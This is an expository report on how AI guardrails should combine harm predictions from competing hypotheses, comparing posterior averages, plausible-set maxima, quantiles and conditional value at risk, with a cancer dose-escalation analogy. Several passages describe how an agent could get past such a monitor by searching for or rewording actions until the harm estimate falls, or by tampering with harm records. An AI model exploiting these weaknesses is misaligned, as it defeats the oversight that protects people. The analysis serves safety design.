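# Estimating harm between the posterior average and the worst case: quantiles, conditional value at risk and coherent risk measures

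## Many hypotheses, one harm estimate

In AI safety, a guardrail is a check that estimates how likely an AI system's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The estimate depends on a hypothesis about how the world works, and usually several hypotheses fit the available data. For the same action, one may imply a one in a thousand chance of harm and another a nine in ten chance. The guardrail needs a single number to compare with its threshold, and the rule that reduces these probabilities to one number can alone determine whether the action goes ahead.

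One could average the predictions of harm, giving more weight to more probable accounts, or take the worst prediction from any credible account. Averaging can give too little weight to a warning from an improbable account that happens to be true. Taking the worst case can block almost every action, since a large set of accounts will usually include at least one that predicts harm from a harmless action. Several rules fall between these two. A quantile is a level of harm that the predictions exceed only with some small probability. Conditional value at risk averages only the highest predictions of harm, up to a chosen share of the total probability. It is one of the coherent risk measures, a family that mathematicians working on financial risk defined by four conditions on how a cautious estimate should behave.

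### A committee with one correct member

This report takes its formulation of the problem from *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024). They imagine a committee of wise people, each with a theory of the world. All the theories fit the data equally well, one of them is correct, and nobody knows which. Someone proposes an action, and every member states how likely it is to cause harm. An equal vote works well enough when the majority agrees with the correct member, but if the correct member is in the minority, the committee may approve a dangerous action. A blunt remedy is to adopt the highest probability that any member gives. Because the correct member is on the committee, the true probability of harm cannot be higher than that.

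Hypotheses are not equally credible, so the formal version gives them weights. A hypothesis (Bengio and colleagues say "theory") is one complete candidate account of how the world produces observations and harm. Each hypothesis starts with a prior weight, its probability before any data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the observed data, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior weight, w. Each hypothesis also yields a harm prediction, h, the probability of harm that it assigns to the proposed action in the given context. For example, if a hypothesis models how actions lead from one state of the world to the next, h is the sum, over all possible next states, of the probability of reaching the state times the probability that the state is harmful.

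Harm is a yes-or-no variable in this setting. Developers do not need to write a formal rule for it, but they do need some process that generates information about it. Bengio and colleagues leave building that process to future work. They assume that the posterior already includes any ambiguity in the safety specification, so two hypotheses may agree about everything that will happen and differ only over whether it counts as harm.

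The guardrail's designers would like to know the true hypothesis's prediction of harm, but they do not know which hypothesis is true, so they aim for an upper bound on that prediction that they can compute. The check is run again for every proposed action. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a blog post about the paper, Bengio explains that this is because tests before deployment are spot checks, and passing them does not show what the system will do under conditions the testers did not think of.

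### The posterior average

The posterior average is the sum of the harm predictions, each multiplied by its posterior weight:

average = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

Statisticians also call the posterior average the posterior predictive probability of harm. For anyone who accepts the prior, it is the probability of harm given the data. Here is a small example with five hypotheses, lettered from the most probable to the least.

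| Hypothesis | Posterior weight (w) | Harm prediction (h) | w × h |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0050 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.0160 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.0090 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0331 |

The average is 0.033. Unlikely hypotheses do affect it, since D and E together hold a twentieth of the weight and contribute three quarters of the average. But a hypothesis can never add more to the average than its weight. If E made harm certain instead of very likely, the average would rise only from 0.0331 to 0.0341.

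Suppose instead that all five hypotheses assign harm a probability of 0.033. The posterior average is the same as in the table, but the remaining uncertainty is chance within a hypothesis, as with the next roll of a die known to be fair. In the table, the predictions differ by a factor of 900, and most of the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it is about which hypothesis is true. More data could reduce this uncertainty by moving weight between A and D, whereas past rolls don't help predict the next roll of a fair die. A guardrail that uses only the posterior average must treat the two situations alike.

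### The plausible set and its maximum

Taking the maximum over every hypothesis with any weight at all would be hopeless in practice, as there is nearly always some bizarre hypothesis on which the action is a disaster. Bengio and colleagues take the maximum over a smaller collection, the plausible set. List the hypotheses from the heaviest to the lightest as i₁, i₂, i₃ and so on, and fix a number α above 0 and no greater than 1. The plausible set is then

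I^α = { iₙ : w(iₙ) ≥ α × (w(i₁) + w(i₂) + … + w(iₙ)) }

A hypothesis belongs to the set if its weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of itself and all heavier hypotheses. Going down the list, the weights shrink while the running total grows, so once one hypothesis fails the test, all the lighter ones fail too. At α = 1, only the heaviest hypothesis remains. For any smaller α, the set is still finite, even if the list of hypotheses is infinite. Each new member must raise the running total by a factor of at least 1/(1 − α), and the total cannot exceed one. If the heaviest hypothesis has weight 0.60 and α is 0.02, the set has at most 26 members.

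The plausible-set maximum is the highest harm prediction among the hypotheses in the set. For the five hypotheses in the table, the ratios of weight to running total are 1, 0.294, 0.105, 0.040 and 0.010. At α = 0.10 the set contains A, B and C, and the maximum is 0.05. At α = 0.02 the set also contains D, and the maximum is 0.40. At α = 0.005 the set contains all five, and the maximum is 0.90.

### Why the true hypothesis keeps its weight

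The choice of α is constrained by a lower bound on the posterior weight of the true hypothesis. For any failure probability δ, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that this weight never falls below δ times the prior weight, however much data arrives. With a prior weight of 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the lower bound is 0.01. The result assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list with a prior weight above zero. It does not require the observations to be independent, so it can apply to an agent that changes the kind of data it collects as it learns.

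The proof uses W, defined as one divided by the weight of the true hypothesis. When an observation arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies that weight by p/m, and so multiplies W by m/p. Here p is the probability that the true hypothesis gave to the observation, and m is the weighted average of the probabilities that all the hypotheses gave to it. Observations occur with the probabilities p that the true hypothesis gives them, so the expected value of m/p is the sum of p × m/p over the possible observations. The p's cancel, leaving the sum of the m's, which is at most one. W therefore does not increase in expectation from one step to the next, which makes it a supermartingale.

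Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 0.2, the share starts at 5. If it had a better than one in twenty chance of ever reaching 100, a buyer could plan to sell at that price and would collect more than 5 on average. Since nobody can expect such a profit, the chance is at most one in twenty. W reaches 100 exactly when the weight of the true hypothesis drops to 0.01, so the chance of that drop is also at most one in twenty. Ville's inequality, from 1939, is the general form of this argument.

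No proof can give a higher floor in general. Suppose there are only two hypotheses. The true one assigns probability δ to a particular first observation, its rival assigns it probability one, and both model all later observations as fair coin flips. That observation occurs with probability δ. If it does, and the true hypothesis had a small prior weight, its posterior weight drops to almost exactly δ times the prior. It stays there because the two hypotheses assign the same probabilities to everything that follows.

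The bound on harm now takes very little work. Let α be smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis then always has a weight of at least α. Any hypothesis that heavy is in the plausible set, because the running total on the right-hand side of the definition is never more than one. And if the true hypothesis is in the set, its harm prediction cannot exceed the set's maximum:

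true probability of harm ≤ highest h in I^α, at all times and in all contexts, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α < δ × (prior weight of the true hypothesis)

This condition is hard to meet. Nobody knows which hypothesis is true, so nobody knows its prior weight, and a designer has to argue for a lower limit. Because no prior weight exceeds one, α must also be smaller than δ. The example's setting of α = 0.10 therefore cannot support a guarantee with a failure probability of ten per cent or less, whatever the prior. At δ = 0.05, setting α = 0.02 requires the true hypothesis to have started with a weight above 0.4, and α = 0.005 requires a weight above 0.1. With a thousand equally probable hypotheses, α would have to be below 0.00005, and a set that inclusive will keep hypotheses that the data have almost ruled out.

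Bengio and colleagues also prove two bounds that use the product of weight and harm prediction. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and no two hypotheses are the same distribution, the posterior converges on the truth. From some point on, the hypothesis with the largest product w × h predicts at least as much harm as the true one. In the table, that hypothesis is D, which predicts 0.40. The theorem does not establish when that point comes. Without the independence assumption, the largest product, divided by δ times the true hypothesis's prior weight, still bounds the true probability of harm. With δ = 0.05 and a prior weight of 0.2, the example gives 0.016/0.01 = 1.6, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1. They give this tendency to overshoot as their reason for preferring the plausible set.

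The plausible set seems especially well suited to handling hypotheses that differ only in what the harm variable stands for. Suppose it stands for actual harm under one hypothesis and for an entry in the harm records under another. While the recording works properly, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative weight. Their predictions can differ for an action that would tamper with the records, which may be harmful under the first hypothesis and harmless under the second. If α is small enough, both are very likely to be in the plausible set until the recording first fails, so a guardrail that uses the maximum can block that first act of tampering. An average would depend on the relative weight the prior gave them.

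### Designs since 2024

Later work by overlapping groups of authors has moved towards the average. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without having goals of its own, as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would warn if the probability of harm passed a threshold, and also if harm was plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. The second condition is a worst-case rule, but it covers interpretations of the goals rather than complete accounts of the world. LawZero, which is developing Scientist AI, still expects it to provide guardrails for agentic systems.

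*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the formal treatment that followed, omits the worst-case clause and defines a guardrail that uses a single posterior estimate. The guardrail blocks an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a threshold α. (This α is unrelated to the α of the plausible set.) For instance, an increase in the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.033 raises the log-odds by about 3.5. The system can compute a probability directly or by averaging over explanations that it samples. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which studies whether current language models are consistent across these two methods, identifies agreement between them with the law of total probability, which is the formula for the posterior average.

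As the 2026 paper notes, a reading of the safety goals that implies danger pushes the estimate towards withholding without any special provision. Under averaging, however, the reading's weight limits this effect, so a reading that is improbable but correct may have little influence. The caution in this design comes from the threshold, which the designers are supposed to set low enough to allow for estimation errors; a threshold that adjusts itself to the estimated error is an idea for future work. The 2024 bound concerned harm under the true hypothesis, whereas the 2026 theorem measures danger by the posterior itself. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the later paper that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards.

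In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) suggests replacing the guardrail's point estimate with a set of probabilities and testing the highest, so that the system could deploy, abstain or defer. Heitzig makes the suggestion briefly, in a paper mainly about self-fulfilling forecasts, and does not specify how wide the set of harm probabilities should be. With the plausible set, α controls this width.

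### Room for a rule in between

A guardrail with a threshold of 0.2 would easily let the action in the table through if it used the posterior average. If it used the plausible-set maximum, it would let the action through at α = 0.10 and block it at α = 0.02. Lowering α from 0.041 to 0.040 raises the estimate from 0.05 to 0.40 because D enters the plausible set, even though the action and the evidence are the same. The estimate then stays at 0.40 even if D becomes the leading hypothesis, as long as E stays out of the set.

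The average changes smoothly as the weights change, but at this threshold E could not cause a block on its own, even if it predicted certain harm. If E is the true hypothesis, the guardrail approves an action that has a 90 per cent chance of causing harm.

Setting α very small for the sake of safety can make the harm estimate far too high, because some simple hypotheses may fit even an enormous dataset and still classify harmless actions as harmful. Bengio and colleagues put this first among their open problems in 2024, and in their simulations a guardrail with α close to 0 rejected almost every action. Bengio describes the goal as "moderate overcautiousness", meaning an estimate that does not fall below the true probability of harm and does not massively exceed it.

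A rule between the average and the maximum would give predictions of high harm more influence than the average does, while still taking the hypotheses' weights into account. The bound would not automatically hold for such a rule, because the proof requires an estimate at least as high as the true hypothesis's own harm prediction, even when that hypothesis's weight has fallen to its floor.

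## The case for averaging and the objections to it

Anyone who wants a guardrail to use something other than the posterior average has to answer a short argument that the average is enough:

1. The proposed action either causes harm or does not.
2. The probability that it causes harm, given the data, is the posterior average.
3. The expected loss from approving the action is proportional to that probability.
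4. The guardrail should approve the action if and only if approving has a lower expected loss than blocking.
5. Therefore the guardrail needs to know nothing about the posterior except its average.

The second step is the law of total probability. Harm can occur with any one of the hypotheses true. These cases are mutually exclusive and each has probability w × h, so their probabilities add up to the average. The third step follows from the first. If harm causes a loss of L and its absence causes none, the expected loss is L × p + 0 × (1 − p) = Lp, where p is the posterior average. If blocking the action gives up a benefit worth B, approval is the better choice whenever p is below B/L.

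A threshold of 0.2 therefore suits a harm that is five times as bad as losing the benefit. If losing the benefit counts as a loss of 1, approving the action in the table has an expected loss of 5 × 0.0331, or about 0.17, and blocking it has a loss of 1. The guardrail should approve the action, and should also approve it if all five hypotheses predict 0.033. A defender of averaging can admit that the average does not distinguish these two situations and reply that this decision gives no reason to do so. Caution about severe harms belongs in L. If the harm is a hundred times as bad as losing the benefit, the threshold falls to 0.01, and the average is high enough to block the action. A designer who sets the threshold this way and also raises the estimate may be counting the same danger twice.

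The argument is valid, so an objector has to reject a premise, stated or unstated. One unstated premise is that the guardrail can only approve or block, whereas Heitzig's proposal also lets it defer. If waiting would reveal the true hypothesis, the guardrail could approve under A, B and C and block under D and E, which would raise the expected net benefit from 0.83 to 0.91. If all five hypotheses predicted 0.033, waiting would gain nothing. The spread of the predictions therefore matters even to someone who minimises expected loss, but only for deciding whether to gather more information before acting.

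### The prior and the actual world

The law of total probability holds for any probabilities, and here they depend on the prior. If E's prior odds were ten times higher, the average would be 0.105 instead of 0.033, and if they were twenty-five times higher, it would just exceed 0.2. Designers could easily disagree by that much about such an improbable hypothesis. The data so far cannot settle the disagreement if E and its rivals predicted the same observations.

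Every rule that starts from posterior weights has this weakness to some degree. The plausible-set bound, for instance, requires a lower limit on the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Doubt about the prior is a reason to want a margin of safety, but a lower threshold would provide one without changing the rule.

The premise about minimising expected loss is more open to doubt. The action in the table would cause harm in about 3.3 per cent of worlds sampled at random from the posterior. But people live in only one world, and a regulator may want assurance about that one. Unlike the average, the bound proved by Bengio and colleagues provides this assurance, at the chosen failure probability.

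Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, notes that taking the expected value within each model is natural when a system runs many times in the same environment, because good and bad luck average out between runs. Uncertainty about which hypothesis is true does not average out, since the same hypothesis is true on every run. Rigter also discusses an argument that passengers and regulators would find little reassurance in hearing that a self-driving car typically avoids crashes, and more in knowing that its designers made it conservative even in unlikely situations.

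A defender of averaging would answer that nobody can act on the true hypothesis without knowing which one it is, and that protecting against an improbable hypothesis makes outcomes worse under all the probable ones. Rigter similarly criticizes worst-case methods because they can sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to improve a very unlikely one. Neither side is mistaken about probability, but they want different things. Minimizing expected loss gives the best bet to someone who accepts the prior, while someone who wants a guarantee must usually accept a higher expected loss to get it.

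### An agent that searches for low estimates

So far we have assumed that the action being checked was not selected for its score, but in practice an agent may compare many candidate actions and submit the one that scores best. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that choosing the option with the best estimate leads to disappointment on average, even if each estimate is unbiased, because the choice favours options whose errors make them look better than they are. With three equally good options and independent, normally distributed errors, the best estimate overstates the truth by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, and this finding still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the original numbers. When the estimates are of costs, *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) explains that the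 lowest estimate tends to understate the true cost, because the average of a minimum is never more than the minimum of the averages (a case of Jensen's inequality).

Suppose that every candidate action has a true harm probability of 0.3. An unbiased but noisy estimator gives 0.3 for 80 per cent of actions, 0.1 for 10 per cent and 0.5 for the other 10 per cent. If a guardrail approves actions with estimates below 0.2, a randomly chosen action has a 10 per cent chance of approval. An agent that tries twenty actions has an 88 per cent chance of finding one that passes, and any action that passes is three times as likely to cause harm as estimated. The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in the blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) that the optimizer's decisions need not be bad, since the curse lies in overestimating their value. But a guardrail compares the estimate with a fixed threshold,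 so an over-optimistic estimate can make it approve an action it should reject.

An exact posterior under a correct prior is not subject to the winner's curse. In the example, the correct prior would put every action at 0.3, and a reading of 0.1 would not change that. If the agent chooses on the basis of data that the guardrail also has, the choice gives the guardrail no new information. *Demystifying the bias from selective inference* (Lu and Deng, 2016) traces this point to the statistician Philip Dawid, who made it in 1994. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. Restricting attention to the selected cases divides the joint probability of the data and the true value by the overall chance of selection. It divides the probability of the data by the same number, which therefore cancels in the posterior. In the paper's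 10,000 simulated experiments, the raw estimates of the selected effects were too high, while the posterior means under the correct prior had no bias on average.

However, this protection holds only on average over the prior. Mudd and colleagues say that experiments on many different product changes need no correction, but that one is needed when a company tests a single change repeatedly and counts only the tests that the change passes. An agent that submits the same action in different wordings until one gets through resembles the second case. The true hypothesis also stays the same throughout the agent's search. If it is E, a low average will do little to keep the agent away from actions that only E identifies as dangerous.

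The escape depends on the prior, the data and the calculation all being right. In simulations by Mudd and colleagues, a prior that made large effects too improbable pulled the estimates of real large effects too far towards zero, and in the extreme case the results were worse than with no correction. Leaving out data can also cause errors. In an example from Lu and Deng, ten treatments have correlated true effects, and the highest score is 3.25. The posterior mean for that treatment is 0.65 when calculated from its score alone, but 0.40 after allowing for its being the highest of ten. A guardrail that scores each action in isolation could make a similar error.

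The agent may also know something that the guardrail does not, in which case its choice is evidence. Mudd and colleagues simulated a mild version of this, in which the selection used two correlated measures and the analysis used only one. The standard posterior estimate got worse as the correlation rose.

Real guardrails would also have to approximate the posterior, probably with a neural network, and a search for low estimates of harm tends to find the places where the approximation is wrong. Rigter describes this problem when developers optimise an agent's behaviour inside a learned model of its environment. The agent exploits regions that the data did not cover, where the model is inaccurate. Bengio and colleagues' list of open problems includes how to ensure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

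This is a good reason to distrust a low average, but a weaker reason to prefer another rule. An agent can also search for actions with a low quantile or a low maximum. These may be harder to exploit if the hypotheses err in different places, because several of them must then be wrong about the same action. But the predictions may well share errors if one network computes them all, and the advantage could then disappear.

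### Twenty-five actions instead of one

For a single yes-or-no event, expected loss is linear in probability because there are only two possible outcomes. When several harms can occur and their total loss is not proportional to their number, this linearity is not enough to justify averaging.

Episodes in the simulations by Bengio and colleagues last for up to 25 actions. Suppose an agent takes the action in the table 25 times, and that the outcomes are independent once the true hypothesis is fixed. A hypothesis with harm prediction h then gives a probability of 1 − (1 − h)²⁵ to at least one harm. Averaging this over the five hypotheses gives 0.19. If every hypothesis predicts 0.033, the answer is 0.57. The expected number of harms is 0.83 in both cases, but its distribution is very different:

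| Number of harms in 25 actions | Five hypotheses as in the table | All hypotheses predict 0.033 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| At least 2 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| At least 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| At least 5 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| At least 10 | 0.03 | 0.000000003 |

Over repeated actions, uncertainty about the hypothesis makes at least one harm less likely but a long run of harms much more likely, because each outcome is evidence about which hypothesis is true. The average probability of harm starts at 0.033. It falls to 0.019 after one harmless action, which shifts weight towards the mild hypotheses, and rises to 0.45 after one harmful action. If all the hypotheses agreed on 0.033, the average would stay there whatever happened.

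Whether the spread makes the sequence worse therefore depends on the loss. If the first harm is fatal, or ends the episode as in the simulations, only the top row matters, and uncertainty about the hypothesis makes the sequence safer. If society can absorb one accident but not ten, the bottom rows matter more. With a loss equal to the square of the number of harms, the expected loss is 9.7 under the table's hypotheses and 1.5 if they all agree. But a guardrail with a threshold of 0.2 that updates its estimate after each harm would block the action after the first one, preventing most of the long runs. Repetition alone is not a reason to prefer a more cautious rule than the average.

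A harm threshold for one action can be far too lenient for a sequence. Bengio and colleagues note that a harm probability of 0.1 at every step gives a 93 per cent chance of harm over 25 steps. In their simulations, even a guardrail given the true hypothesis allowed frequent explosions at a threshold of 0.1. Someone who minimises expected loss can deal with this by averaging the loss from the whole sequence over the hypotheses. This is still averaging, but the average for a single action is no longer enough.

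### Risk measures on outcomes and on hypotheses

A designer who rejects the expected-loss argument might reach for a risk measure such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share β of the probability. Where the designer applies it makes a great difference. Suppose it goes on the outcome itself, scored 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. If the posterior average p is at least β, the worst share consists entirely of harm and its average is 1. If p is smaller, harm fills only p out of β. So

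CVaR of the harm event = min(1, p/β)

With β = 0.05, the action in the table gets 0.66, and so does an action for which every hypothesis predicts 0.0331. For any threshold c below 1, blocking when p/β exceeds c is the same as blocking when p exceeds βc, so the calculation only changes the threshold. A quantile of the outcome also depends only on p, since it is 1 if p exceeds β and 0 otherwise. In general, any rule that uses only the probabilities of the two outcomes is a function of p.

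Applying CVaR to the harm predictions gives a different result. The 5 per cent of the posterior with the highest predictions consists of D and E, whose average prediction is (0.016 + 0.009)/0.05 = 0.50. For the action on which all the hypotheses agree, CVaR is 0.033. Applying CVaR to outcomes gave a higher number for both actions, but only applying it to predictions distinguishes between them.

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, draw the same distinction with utility functions, which turn an agent's total reward into a measure of how good it is. One can apply the function to the reward within each model and then average over models, or take each model's expected reward first and apply the function to that. Treat harm as a reward of −1 and its absence as 0. The first method gives (1 − h)U(0) + hU(−1) for each hypothesis. This is linear in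 h, so averaging it over the posterior brings back p. The second gives U(−h), and if U is curved, the average of U(−h) depends on how far apart the predictions are. With the exponential utility that they use, the second method amounts to estimating harm as

(1/k) × ln(w₁eᵏʰ¹ + w₂eᵏʰ² + …)

where a larger k means more caution. At k = 10 the estimate for the table is 0.44, and it is again 0.033 if all the hypotheses agree.

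A measure on outcomes can depend on the spread when the outcome is more than a yes or no. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, observe that earlier methods took the expected value within each model and applied risk aversion only across models. They instead apply CVaR to the total reward from a sequence of actions. This equals the expected reward against an adversary who can multiply the probability of any complete history by at most 1/β. Within that limit, the adversary can make bad models more probable, bad luck within a model more probable, or both. For the 25 actions above, the CVaR of the number of harms at β = 0.05 is about 12.5 under the table's hypotheses and 3.2 if they all agree. A guardrail that evaluates one harm event at a time does not have this sensitivity to the spread.

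One can also apply one risk measure within each model and a second across the models, as Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2021) do in *SENTINEL*. If the first measure is CVaR over the worst half of the outcomes, it doubles each harm prediction, up to a limit of 1. Applying CVaR at β = 0.05 to the results then gives 0.84 for the action in the table. In their simulation of highway driving with ten cars, an agent trained with both measures crashed less often than a version that simply averaged across the models. This is only indirect evidence about guardrails, because the test concerned driving rewards and a particular learning algorithm. For a single yes-or-no harm, the first measure only raises the individual predictions, so the second has to supply any extra weight for an improbable hypothesis that predicts disaster.

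## Posterior quantiles

Of the risk measures that a designer can apply to harm predictions, the posterior quantile is the simplest. The designer chooses a tail mass β, the share of posterior weight that may lie above the estimate. The estimate is then the smallest number t such that the hypotheses predicting more than t have a combined weight of at most β:

q(β) = the smallest t for which P(h > t) ≤ β

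Here P(h > t) is the total posterior weight of the hypotheses whose predictions exceed t. To find the quantile by hand, start from the highest prediction and add up the weights until the next hypothesis would take the total past β. That hypothesis's prediction is the estimate. The running example gives these values:

| Tail mass (β) | Hypotheses above the estimate | Posterior quantile |
|---|---|---|
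| 0.40 or more | B, C, D, E | 0.001 |
| 0.15 to just under 0.40 | C, D, E | 0.01 |
| 0.05 to just under 0.15 | D, E | 0.05 |
| 0.01 to just under 0.05 | E | 0.40 |
| Below 0.01 | none | 0.90 |

So the estimate is 0.01 at β = 0.20, 0.05 at β = 0.10 and 0.40 at β = 0.02.

A guardrail can apply the rule without computing the quantile, by adding up the weights of the hypotheses that predict more than a threshold c. The quantile exceeds c exactly when this total, P(h > c), exceeds β. At c = 0.2 these hypotheses are D and E, which together weigh 0.05, so the guardrail blocks the action if β is below 0.05 and approves it otherwise. The rule uses the combined weight of these hypotheses, whereas a hypothesis's membership of the plausible set depends on its own weight.

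### Confidence levels, tail masses, costs and rewards

Seismologists call a quantile a fractile, and financial analysts call a quantile of losses value at risk (VaR). *A Bayesian Risk Approach to Data-driven Stochastic Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and Zhou, 2016) applies VaR to a posterior in the way described here. It calculates the expected cost under each candidate value of an unknown parameter, then takes a quantile of those expected costs.

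Wu and colleagues label VaR by a confidence level, the probability that the cost is no higher than the estimate, so their 95 per cent VaR is the quantile at β = 0.05. Under some continuity conditions, the 100 per cent VaR is the worst case over all parameter values. Other authors label VaR by the tail mass, β. Mistaking a tail mass of 0.05 for a confidence level gives the quantile at β = 0.95, which in the example is 0.001 instead of 0.05.

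Authors also differ over whether large numbers are good or bad. *Bayesian Quantile-Based Portfolio Selection* (Bodnar, Lindholm and colleagues, 2020) starts from investment returns, where low values are the danger, and measures risk in the upper tail of the corresponding losses. Switching between costs and rewards is usually harmless, but it can matter when the weights add up to exactly β. Suppose a designer treats −h as a reward and takes its 5 per cent quantile, defined as the smallest value such that the reward has at least a 5 per cent chance of being at or below it. That quantile is −0.40, an estimated harm of 0.40, whereas the definition for costs gives 0.05. With a threshold of 0.2, the guardrail blocks the action under the reward definition but approves it under the cost definition.

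Bodnar and colleagues take their quantile from the predictive distribution of the return itself, which combines random market variation with uncertainty about the parameters. For a single yes-or-no harm, a quantile of the outcome depends only on the posterior average, so the guardrail needs the version Wu and colleagues use. The European Union's Solvency II rules for insurers still use VaR, while the Basel III and IV standards for banks require CVaR. The usual argument for CVaR is that VaR is not subadditive and so fails one of the four conditions for a coherent risk measure.

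### When the quantile is below the average

At β = 0.20 the quantile is 0.01, less than a third of the posterior average of 0.033, because the high predictions of D and E account for most of the average but do not affect the quantile. In general, the quantile is no higher than the average exactly when β is at least the total weight of the hypotheses that predict more than the average, which is 0.15 in the example. A designer who replaces the average with the quantile at β = 0.20 to be more careful therefore makes the guardrail more permissive.

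The posterior average can exceed the quantile q by at most β. Hypotheses that predict more than q have a total posterior weight of at most β and cannot predict more than 1, and the others predict at most q, so the average is at most q + β(1 − q). If the guardrail approves an action at a threshold of 0.2, the average is at most 0.216 with β = 0.02, but could be as high as 0.36 with β = 0.20.

The quantile is also never more than the average divided by β, which is a case of Markov's inequality. If hypotheses predicting more than t together weigh more than β, they alone add more than βt to the average. A guardrail that blocks when the quantile at β = 0.05 exceeds 0.2 will therefore never block an action whose average is 0.01 or less. A designer who only wants to block more actions could block at least as many by keeping the average and lowering its threshold to 0.01.

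With plentiful data and a small β, the quantile tends to be above the average. Wu and colleagues assume that observations are independent and that the true model belongs to a smooth family. The posterior is then approximately normal, and the quantile exceeds the average by about zσ/√n, so four times as much data halves the margin. Here n is the number of observations, σ reflects how uncertain the expected cost remains after a single observation, and z is 1.64 for β = 0.05. The approximation is unsuitable for a handful of hypotheses with widely separated predictions, where the quantile jumps from one prediction to the next.

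The quantile also doesn't depend on how bad the predictions above it are. At β = 0.05 the estimate for the table is 0.05, with D and E above it. The estimate would stay the same if D and E both predicted certain harm, which would raise the average from 0.033 to 0.058, or if they both predicted 0.06, which would lower the average to 0.011. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.2 would approve the action in all three cases. Ignoring the size of these predictions is useful when an extreme one comes from a bizarre hypothesis with almost no weight. But an agent that searches for low scores could settle on actions whose danger is predicted only by hypotheses in the share β of the posterior above the quantile.

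### Dose escalation in cancer trials

Doctors have been making decisions with quantiles of this kind since the 1990s. A phase I cancer trial is the first test of a new drug in people, usually patients with advanced disease who have exhausted the available treatments. The investigators record whether each patient has a dose-limiting toxicity, meaning a medically unacceptable side effect, and try to find the maximum tolerated dose, at which a chosen proportion θ of patients would have one. θ is often one third, and it should be lower if the toxicity could be fatal. Investigators generally assume that higher doses are both more effective and more toxic, so they try to approach the maximum tolerated dose without going far beyond it.

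In 1998, Babb, Rogatko and Zacks introduced a method called escalation with overdose control. Its hypotheses are curves that relate the dose to the probability of toxicity, as Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010) explain in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials*. The probability of toxicity at the lowest dose and the maximum tolerated dose determine each curve. The first patient receives the lowest dose, and if that causes a dose-limiting toxicity, the recommendation is to stop the trial. Otherwise the investigators update the weights of the curves after each result. The next patient receives the dose whose posterior probability of being above the maximum tolerated dose equals the feasibility bound, 0.25.

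Because toxicity rises with the dose on every curve, a dose is above the maximum tolerated dose on exactly those curves that give it a toxicity probability h greater than θ. The posterior probability of an overdose is therefore P(h > θ), and requiring it to be 0.25 or less is the test for a quantile guardrail with threshold θ and tail mass β = 0.25. The method gives the patient the highest dose that passes. Tighiouart and Rogatko describe this dose as the lower 25 per cent quantile of the maximum tolerated dose. They use the lower quantile because the unfavourable case is a low maximum tolerated dose.

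Neuenschwander and co-authors (2008) define the restriction directly in terms of toxicity, barring a dose if the posterior probability that its toxicity rate exceeds a limit is too high. According to *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (2020), a trial of the cancer drug ceritinib used a rule of this form. Each new patient got the largest dose with less than a 25 per cent probability that the risk of dose-limiting toxicity exceeded 33 per cent.

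Choosing a posterior quantile can also minimise expected loss. Suppose that missing the maximum tolerated dose causes a loss proportional to the size of the miss, and that overdosing by a given amount is three times as bad as underdosing by the same amount. Tighiouart and Rogatko show that the dose with the lowest expected loss is then the one chosen with a feasibility bound of 0.25. For a general bound β, the ratio of overdosing loss to underdosing loss is (1 − β)/β. The case for averaging in the previous section concerned a yes-or-no decision about a yes-or-no harm, whereas here the decision is a number and errors in one direction are worse. A guardrail's designer can use the same ratio to choose β. A value of 0.05 is right if the designer thinks that underestimating the probability of harm is 19 times as bad as overestimating it by the same amount.

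The main alternative to overdose control is the continual reassessment method, which sets each dose at the best current estimate of the target. Chu, Lin and Shih compared the two in extensive simulations, which Tighiouart and Rogatko summarise. Overdose control, which sets doses by the quantile, gave fewer patients doses above the true maximum tolerated dose, as its inventors intended. But when the bound was fixed at its low starting value, the trials were slower to find the right dose and gave less information about the doses that would have been most useful.

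Many investigators have tried to reduce this drawback by raising the bound during the trial, reasoning that uncertainty is greatest at the start. Once the bound reaches 0.5, each patient receives the posterior median. In a trial of the drug R115777 that began in 1999, the dose could range from 60 to 600 milligrams per square metre of body surface, and the prior treated all values in this range as equally likely to be the maximum tolerated dose. The bound rose from 0.3 to 0.5, a good deal faster than the uncertainty fell. After 33 patients, the 95 per cent interval still ran from 160.5 to 536.1, about three quarters of its width under the prior, and the next dose was the median, 328, which had an even chance of being too high.

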